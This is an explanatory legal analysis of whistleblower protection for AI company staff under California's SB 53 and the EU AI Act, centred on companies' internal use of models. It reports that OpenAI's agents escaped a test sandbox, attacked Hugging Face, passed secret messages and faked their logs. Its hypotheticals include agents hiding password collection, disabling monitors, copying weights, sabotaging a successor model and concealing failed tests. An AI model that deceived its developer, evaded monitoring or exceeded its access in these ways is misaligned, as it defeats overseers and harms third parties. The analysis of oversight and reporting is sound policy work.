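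### Who can receive a report

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The statute doesn't define "federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term is broad but may not include members of Congress.

The colleague who receives the report must also be a covered employee. Someone who reports a concern to human resources therefore might not be protected, unless the person they speak to has authority over them or is also responsible for safety incidents.

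Protection also depends on which state agency a covered employee warns. Section 1107.1 protects a warning of catastrophic risk to the attorney general even when the company has broken no law, but it does not protect the same warning to OES. Employees may choose OES by mistake because it runs a reporting mechanism for critical safety incidents that any member of the public can use. If the company has broken a law, section 1102.5 protects a report to any government agency, including OES.

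Neither section protects employees who go to the press, post online or send documents to an outside safety organisation. The Institute notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. Whoever told the *New York Times* about security concerns among OpenAI's staff could not have relied on SB 53, nor could someone who sent the same information to METR or AIWI.

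This limits what the public can learn from protected reports. SB 53 encourages employees to inform their managers and the government, and outsiders learn what was reported only if managers or officials pass it on. An employee who wants the public to know has to give up the protection or hope that officials will act.

SB 53 forbids any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban addresses a complaint that insiders made about OpenAI in July 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, they said the company's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports. It now states in its policy that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office.

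### The anonymous channel inside the company

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had raised the matter within their company before going to the commission. AIWI expects the share in AI to be at least as high.

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide a channel for anonymous reports. It works as follows:

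1. A covered employee submits a report without giving a name. They must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.
2. Every month, the company tells the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. Since it doesn't know who that person is, it needs a system that can carry messages in both directions.
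3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

The quarterly step makes it harder for middle managers to bury a complaint, and harder for a board that has received a written warning to claim later that it didn't know. The monthly updates help the employee decide what to do next, such as going to the attorney general if the company is doing nothing.

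SB 53 requires a "reasonable" internal reporting process but doesn't define the word. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could let its in-house lawyers run the process, even though their duty is to the company. Transformer reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's channels already ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if an employee who used them sued.

SB 53 also doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The Institute thinks companies will often be able to, particularly if only covered employees can use the channel. Suppose a company treats 40 people as covered, and one of them reports that managers ignored the results of a test. If only six of the 40 saw the results, and two of them were on leave when the report came in, the company can narrow the likely reporters to four before it looks at the writing style.

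Opening the channel to all staff would enlarge the pool of possible authors. The Institute believes section 1102.5 would protect other employees who used it to report a violation of law, because the people who run the channel have authority to investigate. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to give those employees access. A larger pool would also help less with reports about internal use than with reports on most other subjects, because a useful report about an unreleased model contains details that only a few people know. Leaving out those details protects the author but gives the company less to investigate.

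An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but if the company identifies them, section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only where they also had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

### Which companies have to provide a channel

The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only large ones must provide the anonymous channel. It is hard to say which companies fall into either category. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large.

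That count is now almost certainly too low. A month before it, Anthropic had published a framework to comply with SB 53, and *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves". Only large frontier developers have to publish such a framework, so Anthropic appears to accept that it is one. The statute adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, and SpaceX, which owns xAI's models, takes in far more than $500 million a year, so those models probably come from a large developer too. Google and Meta also easily meet the revenue test, so their status depends only on whether they have trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold.

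Outsiders can't tell from the documents SB 53 requires whether the law applies to a particular company. A transparency report must list a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but it doesn't have to say how much computing was used to train the model. The law also doesn't create a register of developers. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law applies to a company.

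### What companies have published about their own policies

SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, but two have. OpenAI was the first, in October 2024, and it issued a revised version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites employees to report anything that might break the law or company policy, or could create a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI. That threshold is much lower than catastrophic risk, and the policy doesn't distinguish covered employees from others. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy among frontier AI companies, but AIWI had advised OpenAI's leadership on the earlier version, so it had some stake in the result.

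Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing rules in December 2025. According to AIWI, the document covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, a reporting tool. At the time, reports went to Jared Kaplan, the executive in charge of the safety policy, or to the company's president if they concerned Kaplan. The document also seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel, which is more than SB 53 does for them.

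AIWI wrote in the same month that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. But a company can have a broad policy without publishing it. In November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google and Anthropic 10 points each for the range of people their policies protected, and OpenAI 3. All three companies averaged just under 5 overall.

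### What the authorities can do with a report

A covered employee can reach the attorney general through the office's existing whistleblower hotline for corporate wrongdoing. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the attorney general must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. Officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential, but only during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI overstates the gap for the hotline when it writes that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements at all.

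After that, the rules protect the company's secrets more clearly than the employee's identity. The attorney general and OES can send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security, but the rules don't list the employee's confidentiality among those risks.

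If the report shows that a large developer has broken SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the statute's civil penalties. Officials can do least when the company has broken no law, and only covered employees can make such reports. In the Institute's view, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in these cases, OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established that such risks fall under its jurisdiction.

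California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which doesn't rely on SB 53, may change this. If the courts accept Attorney General Bonta's argument, he could use a covered employee's report about dangerous conduct even when it shows no breach of SB 53. That would be easier when the conduct has already harmed someone, as the attack on Hugging Face did, than when the report warns about a model that has not yet left the company's computers.

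OES must review the incident reports that companies submit, but under the statute it only "may" review those from the public. A contractor or engineer who fills in the public form can't be sure that anyone will read it. Unlike the attorney general, though, OES receives the companies' confidential summaries of risk from internal use. An employee's report could show that a summary left something out, but that report will probably have gone to the attorney general. The Institute recommends that the two offices work together closely, and in such a case they would have to, since each may hold only part of the evidence.

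An employee who reports to the attorney general may never learn what happened to the report. SB 53 requires companies to send monthly updates to people who use the internal channel, but it doesn't require the attorney general to do the same. His office is also reluctant to discuss its work in public. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53, the office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

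From 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the disclosures his office has reviewed. It will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and here the statute does require him to protect the confidentiality of covered employees. The report need cover only disclosures that covered employees made under the new sections. It need not count an engineer outside that group who reports that her company has ignored its framework, or a safety researcher who uses only the internal channel.

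## When does a worry about internal AI use qualify for protection in California?

SB 53 can leave a safety researcher unprotected because of what she is worried about, even if she is clearly a covered employee and takes her worry to the right office. Reports of legal violations, which any employee can make, will probably cover more dangerous internal use than warnings of catastrophe, even though a warning of catastrophe seems the natural way to report it.

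### Warnings of a catastrophe

New York's whistleblower law protects employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, which makes its protection much narrower. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to a single person is enough under New York's law.

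Under the enacted text, a catastrophic risk has to meet five conditions:

1. It comes from the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model. "Use" includes internal use, so the company need not have released the model.
2. It is "foreseeable and material". SB 53 doesn't define either word, and it doesn't set a minimum probability.
3. At least 51 people could be killed or seriously hurt, or property damage could exceed $1 billion, and the company's activity would contribute materially to that harm. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage.
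4. All of this harm would arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, a model would do one of the three things the law lists: help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. The Institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report. If a model threatened hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times, the deaths might not count as a single incident. Cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out don't count either, however large. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that such activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

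The wording may be broader on indirect harm, which matters for internal use. Suppose a model that helps build its successor secretly weakens the successor's safety training, and the successor later helps someone make a biological weapon. The definition refers to the company's use of "a foundation model" and to an incident involving "a foundation model", without requiring them to be the same model. An employee could therefore argue that the internal model's sabotage creates a catastrophic risk, but she would still have to explain why the chain of events was foreseeable.

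Because the law sets a minimum amount of harm but no minimum probability, it can protect a warning about the smaller of two expected losses and not the larger. Imagine that two covered employees each warn about an agent their company uses internally:

- One agent keeps probing other organisations' systems. The employee thinks there is a 1% chance that it will break into a hospital group's network and cause $5 billion in damage. The expected loss is $50 million.
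- The other agent has access to a cloud company's systems. The employee thinks it is 80% likely to attack them and cause $200 million in damage. The expected loss is $160 million.

SB 53 probably protects the employee's warning about the hospitals if she has evidence for it. The company could argue that a 1% risk isn't "material". But catastrophes are rarely likely, so requiring a high probability would make the provision almost useless, and SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally. The danger must also be to "public health or safety", which a threat to hospitals fits better than a threat to a payment network, where the company could argue that only money was at stake. The Legislature presumably didn't intend this requirement to override the $1 billion threshold in its own definition, but an employee who warned about a payment network would have to test that in court.

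The employee's warning about the cloud company doesn't qualify as a catastrophic risk, and it wouldn't even if she had much better evidence or the attack also reduced the victim's market value by $2 billion. To gain protection, she would have to show that she reasonably believed her employer was breaking a law.

### Incidents that have already happened

If a company doesn't report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, any employee can report that failure. But three of the four kinds of incident require harm, so employees often won't be able to report on this basis until someone has been hurt.

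| Kind of incident | Must harm have happened? | What it might look like in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Yes, a death or bodily injury | An agent copies the weights to an outside server, and criminals use them in an attack that injures someone |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes | An agent attacks a hospital network by itself, and 60 patients die |
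| Loss of control of a model | Yes, a death or bodily injury | An agent ignores an order to stop and damages laboratory equipment, which injures a technician |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | An agent edits its logs to hide that it is collecting passwords |

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one technician. But a covered employee who warns beforehand that an agent might injure a technician has no protection under the law, because one injury isn't a catastrophe and the company hasn't yet failed to report anything. The Institute regards this as a missed opportunity. If SB 53 protected warnings about the risk of a critical safety incident, it could help companies prevent incidents as well as report them. The gap is odd because the law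 defines covered employees by their responsibility for the risk of such incidents.

Deception by a model can be a critical safety incident even if it harms nobody, so it is the category that matters most for everyday internal use. For example, a coding agent might edit its logs to hide its actions from the company's monitoring system without harming anyone. Whether this is a critical safety incident depends mainly on what the agent was hiding. If it was concealing a failed test to make its work look better, the company could reasonably say that the risk of a catastrophe hadn't materially increased. If it was collecting passwords for systems it had no permission to enter, an employee would have a good argument that the risk had materially increased.

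In the case of the passwords, SB 53 probably protects a covered employee who goes to the attorney general straight away, because she can describe a specific danger and a model evading its developer's control. She would also need grounds to believe that the agent could cause catastrophic harm. An engineer who isn't a covered employee would usually be protected only after the 15 days had passed without a report from the company, unless the company had already broken some other rule.

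The agent must also have deceived the company, and discovering that it could may not be enough. SB 53 requires a model that "uses deceptive techniques", whereas OpenAI announced in October only that its internal agents were able to disable monitoring. An agent that disables a monitor openly might not meet the definition either.

### Broken promises and missing reports

To warn of a catastrophe, an employee has to predict how much harm a model could do. To report a violation, she has to compare what the company did with what it promised or what the law requires. For internal use, three violations matter most:

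- The company hasn't followed its own frontier AI framework, for example what it says there about securing the weights of unreleased models.
- The company has made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. It might claim to monitor every internal agent, for example, when a third of them run without a monitor. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it also seems to apply to the confidential summaries that companies send to OES.
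- The company hasn't sent OES an incident report or a summary of risk from internal use when it was due.

A broken promise or a false statement is a violation even if nobody could have been hurt, so an employee who reports one doesn't need to estimate casualties. She doesn't need to be a covered employee either. Outsiders have few other ways to discover such violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first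 AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the news site Mission Local).

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that the company will finish assessing catastrophic risk before it uses a new model extensively. Managers then give an unreleased model to 900 of the company's 3,000 engineers while the assessment is still under way, and one of the engineers reports this to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, would very probably protect her. She only needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its promise, and she has it because almost a third of the engineers are using the model. This is true even though a court might agree with the company that 900 people isn't "extensive" use, since SB 53 doesn't define the word.

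She would have a much weaker case if the framework had only promised to "consider available assessments when expanding internal access". SB 53 itself doesn't require a company to finish an assessment before using a model internally. It requires the framework to describe how the company reviews assessments and safeguards when making that decision. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Precise promises therefore give employees more to report than vague ones, which creates a bad incentive for companies.

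A company can also change the promises in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change wouldn't excuse a breach of the old version, but it could make the same conduct lawful from then on. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so their employees have fewer kinds of violations to report.

Employees can't easily tell whether their company has failed to report an incident, because reports to OES are confidential. A company could file one without telling the engineer who first noticed the problem. The Institute thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they file a report, so that nobody goes to the attorney general unnecessarily. An employee who isn't sure can raise the incident with a manager first. If nobody had told management before, her message makes it hard for the company to claim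 later that it hadn't discovered the incident.

### How sure an employee has to be

An employee can use a large company's anonymous channel if she has good faith, meaning an honest belief. Protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", so the facts she knows must also support her belief.

For example, two safety researchers might report anonymously that an internal agent has been hiding dangerous behaviour. One has found gaps in the agent's logs that match the times when it was working on sensitive systems, while the other has only heard a rumour. Both are sincere but wrong, because a faulty disk caused the gaps. The researcher who read the logs probably had reasonable cause, but the one who relied on the rumour probably didn't. If the company identified and dismissed him, he would then have no claim under section 1107.1, even though he had used the channel as the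 law intended.

The Institute considers "reasonable cause to believe" a standard that favours whistleblowers, because it lets them speak up before a concern turns into harm. Critics describe a much stricter standard. Luskin writes that employees would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, and that this requirement departs from standard whistleblower law. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, told San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

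Both critics overstate the problem, because an employee doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe will happen, and section 1102.5 already used the same standard of belief. But the standard doesn't lower the threshold of harm. An employee can have strong reasons to think an agent is dangerous without knowing whether it would injure 20 people or 60. The Institute calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and worries that it will discourage people from reporting.

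The company's own documents might help an employee estimate the scale of the danger. A framework must define the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If the company's tests put an internal model above such a threshold, the employee can cite the results instead of making her own estimate. She would still have to explain why the company's use of the model makes the danger specific and substantial.

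A high threshold of harm is a poor filter for weak complaints. It excludes an employee with strong evidence of a $200 million loss but includes one with moderate evidence of a small chance of a $5 billion loss. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI raised a worry about unfair reports in relation to the number of people protected. That worry can also support a high threshold, because if employees could report any concern, the attorney general might receive many weak complaints and miss the serious ones. But the requirement of reasonable cause already removes complaints without a factual basis. Other safety laws also work without such a threshold. According to San Francisco Public Press' comparison, the federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect reports of any safety hazard, and Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial markets, sets no monetary minimum for protection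 against retaliation.

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch are more concerned about how much the law leaves to employees. They argue that a company doesn't have to disclose the specifics of a catastrophic risk, update its assessment when it finds a new one, or act on the danger until harm has occurred. Anyone who wants the state to know earlier must rely on an employee willing to endanger their career. Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), works with people in that position.

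Ganz and Koch make this argument about models that companies have released. For internal use, companies share a little of the burden, because they must send OES summaries of their risk assessments. But if a company hasn't assessed a particular danger, its summary won't cover it. Ganz and Koch hope that OES will specify in detail what the assessments must contain, so that employees rarely need to step in. That would be an improvement, but it may require a new law. SB 53 requires OES to set up a way for companies to submit summaries and lets it accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it doesn't expressly let OES decide what a company's assessments must cover.

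### Whether SB 53 covered the attack on Hugging Face

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow's answer is easy to accept for three of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion.

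Deception is a harder case. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

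The question is then whether they did so in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents evaded their developer's control to carry out a cyberattack that no human had ordered, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct. But the agents seem to have had a narrow aim connected with the test, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Snow may have been right, but the answer isn't obvious, and he gave his answer 16 days before METR published its findings.

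An employee could have had the right to report the attack even if OpenAI had no duty to report it. A covered employee could have argued that the attack revealed a danger of worse ones. An employee outside that group could have reported a possible violation of another law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what the agents did, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A prosecutor might fail to prove a crime because OpenAI didn't intend the attack, but an employee who reports the attack needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

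An employee with evidence that OpenAI had broken its own framework could also have reported that. Outside investigators didn't settle whether it had. Mission Local reports that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. People who worked at OpenAI in May and June could have known things outside the investigation's scope.

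### Calls to widen the law

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but that his work wasn't finished. By September he was emphasising what California had lost when Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because an incident could have triggered it in several ways. San Francisco Public Press' comparison of the two bills partly supports the idea that SB 1047 would have covered more, since it would have protected reports of any risk of serious harm, including before the harm occurred.

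On 4 September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree among themselves on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said such a pact should not replace government action. Because the pact would be voluntary, it wouldn't by itself give employees new legal violations to report.

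OpenAI had already asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so. Its headline may exaggerate the reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 about the costs of fragmented regulation but did not mention SB 53 in the letter.

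OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models bypassing a company's internal security controls, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

These changes could help whistleblowers, although OpenAI didn't present them that way. At present, an OpenAI researcher worried about poor monitoring of agents would have to show that it broke a promise in the company's framework or created a danger of catastrophe. If the law required the monitoring, any employee could report its absence as a violation. The proposal would help less with everyday internal use, because the monitoring requirement would apply to training and evaluation and to dangers for other organisations.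 It might miss an agent that deceives its developer while doing ordinary work on the company's own computers. The request for stronger internal security could fill that gap, depending on how the Legislature worded it.

Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but no amendment widening the definitions appears to have passed by mid-November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November on putting SB 53 into practice, said California would still need to get the government enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's expert panel proposed a shorter deadline for incident reports that month. This would let employees raise a missing report sooner, but it wouldn't change which incidents count.

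## What does EU law protect when someone reports a breach of the AI Act?

Someone who reports an AI company under EU law needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the AI Act or is very likely to, but doesn't have to estimate how many people a model could kill. Contractors and job applicants have the same protection as employees. For most misconduct at an AI company, this protection is better than California's. It is less certain for internal use, because it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that a company has built only for its own use.

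### How the AI Act brings in the directive

The European Union's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), predates the AI Act. It sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as financial services and public procurement, and an annex lists the laws it covers. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

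Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. When the Commission launched a reporting tool in November 2025, it warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act were not yet legally protected. It said the directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since delayed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. But WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the package did not change when the AI Office's enforcement powers begin. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August. Neither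 source mentions Article 87, but the only delays Wilson Sonsini describes concern high-risk systems and the marking of AI-generated content, so the date for whistleblowers almost certainly stayed the same.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the directive covered the AI Act even before August 2026, because the Act is a product safety law and the directive already covered those. Anyone in the EU who reported a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, might have to rely on this argument.

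Each member state has to write a directive's protections into its own law. All of them had done so on paper by July 2025, according to a guide for whistleblowers by Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI. But in 2024 the Commission found that several countries needed to improve both the range of breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also wrote, before August 2026, that member states had yet to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and that some might be late.

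An employee could face a difficult case if their country's whistleblower law lists the EU laws it covers and the country is late in adding the AI Act. The employee could argue that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and that courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can. The employer could reply that Article 87 only points to a directive, and that a directive can't by itself create obligations for a private company. The result might depend on how much room the wording of the national law leaves for interpretation.

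### Who has protection, and for what

The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who have left the company. It also protects individuals who help with a report, and colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation because of it.

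Many of these people have no protection under SB 53. Under EU law, a freelance red-teamer who attacks an unreleased model for a company in Paris could report what he finds with protection, and so could an applicant who hears something alarming in a job interview. Staff of an outside evaluation organisation could probably qualify too, as people working for a contractor or supplier. However, Koivula and Koch note that the protection for helpers extends only to individuals, so it covers a friend who helps an engineer write a report but not an organisation such as AIWI.

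The directive also defines breaches broadly. People can report conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They can report reasonable suspicions as well as facts, and breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to. For example, an engineer might learn that her company will release a model in the EU next week without having assessed whether it could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. She can report this before the release, and the breach doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

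To be protected, people need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it concerned a breach the directive covers. They don't lose protection if an investigation finds that the company did nothing wrong. This matters for reports about companies' internal use of their models, because an employee can reasonably misjudge the law as well as the facts.

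If the company dismisses the engineer two months after her report and she sues, she has to show that she made the report and that the company later harmed her. The court must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation, and the company has to prove that it had another, justified reason. An employer knows much more about its own motives than an employee does, so this reversal of the burden of proof can decide a case.

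The directive also covers trade secrets, which are hard to avoid disclosing in a report about an unreleased model. People can disclose trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to reveal the breach. For example, an engineer could send a regulator the logs in which an agent switches off its monitor, but she would struggle to justify sending the company's entire training code as well. The directive doesn't excuse a separate crime, such as breaking into a colleague's account to get the logs.

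According to Koivula and Koch, the directive doesn't cover reports about defence and security procurement that affect national security, and it doesn't override the confidentiality of communications between lawyers and clients.

### Managers, regulators and the press

An employee can report a breach inside the company, to a public authority, or to both at once. She doesn't have to wait for the company to finish its investigation before going to the authority.

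Under EU law, every company with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel for reports. The company must appoint impartial people to run the channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, keep the reporter's identity confidential and give feedback within three months. In California, a large frontier developer must update anonymous reporters every month. But the European duty doesn't depend on how much computing a company has used to train a model, so employees can easily tell whether it applies to their employer.

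National authorities also have three months to respond, or six in exceptional cases. Koivula and Koch point out that some authorities don't accept anonymous reports. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, lets regulators called "prescribed persons" receive reports in their own field. When Koivula and Koch described the Irish system, the government had not yet designated a prescribed person for AI. People could still report to the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, which takes reports on any subject.

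The directive can also protect people who go to the press or publish information themselves. Under Article 15, they must meet one of these conditions:

- They have already reported to an authority, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the three or six months.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
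- They have reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, because of the particular circumstances. The authority might be colluding with the company, for example, or someone might destroy the evidence.

To meet the directive's first condition, an employee must have reported to an authority. An unanswered internal report is not enough, although Koivula and Koch suggest it is. Suppose an employee reports to her company on 1 February, hears nothing, and calls a newspaper in May. She is protected if she also reported to the authority on 1 February and it has done nothing by May. If she told only the company, she has no protection unless the second or third condition applies.

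Member states have adopted this part of the directive differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort. It still lets the public learn about a company's conduct directly from a protected whistleblower, which SB 53 does not. If agents inside a company were about to copy a dangerous model to servers outside its control, an employee could make a good argument for going public immediately, because nobody could be sure of retrieving every copy. She would also need reasonable grounds to believe the company was breaking EU law.

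### The AI Office's reporting tool

On 24 November 2025, AIWI welcomed the AI Office's new reporting tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. The tool is open to people who work with providers of general-purpose models or are connected to providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says it also covers companies that use such systems. The AI Office has a separate complaints tool for the general public.

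People can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. According to the European Commission, a secure inbox lets them follow the progress of their report and answer questions from the AI Office without revealing who they are. An official might need to ask, for instance, whether an AI agent had permission to edit the logs.

According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms that it has received a report within seven working days, and within 14 it tells the person whether it has the authority to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it gives feedback on what it has done. AIWI, which advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, says that three dedicated members of staff receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. It rates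 these commitments highly but says it can't verify them in practice.

The Commission's page on the tool includes no figures on how many reports the AI Office has received or what happened to them, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used the tool to report unsafe internal use.

The AI Office can do more with a report than it could when it launched the tool. Since August, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases, it can have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini says it is difficult to predict how the AI Office will use these powers, but the office has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first step. If a company put a model on the market before August 2025, it generally has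 until August 2027 to make that model comply, so a report about an older model may not yet reveal a breach.

Koivula and Koch think that national authorities will probably offer whistleblowers the strongest protection, and could refer cases to the AI Office. The directive itself gives people who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, the same protection as those who report to a national authority, so any difference would come from how member states have written their laws.

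Whichever route people choose, they can report concerns that the law doesn't protect them for reporting. AIWI quotes the AI Office as welcoming information about any activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as well as possible violations of the Act. An employee could therefore use the tool to describe a dangerous internal model that breaks no law, and the AI Office would keep her identity confidential. But if her employer worked out who she was and dismissed her, the directive would protect her only if she had reasonable grounds to believe she was reporting a breach.

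### Is unsafe internal use a breach?

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use. It distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model is the trained network. An AI system is what a company builds around a model to do a job, including the interface, the tools and the permission to run code. When engineers connect an unreleased model to the company's code base and computing cluster, it becomes part of a system.

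Under Article 2(1), the Act can apply to a system in several ways:

- A provider puts the system into service in the EU. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
- The person or organisation using the system is in the EU.
- The provider or user is outside the EU, but someone uses the system's output in the EU.

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that each of these can cover internal systems, because none distinguishes a company's own staff from its customers. That is the natural reading of "own use". Pistillo also considers whether giving a system to staff could count as "placing on the market", since the Act defines this to include free supply for use in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo has doubts about this reading, which would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

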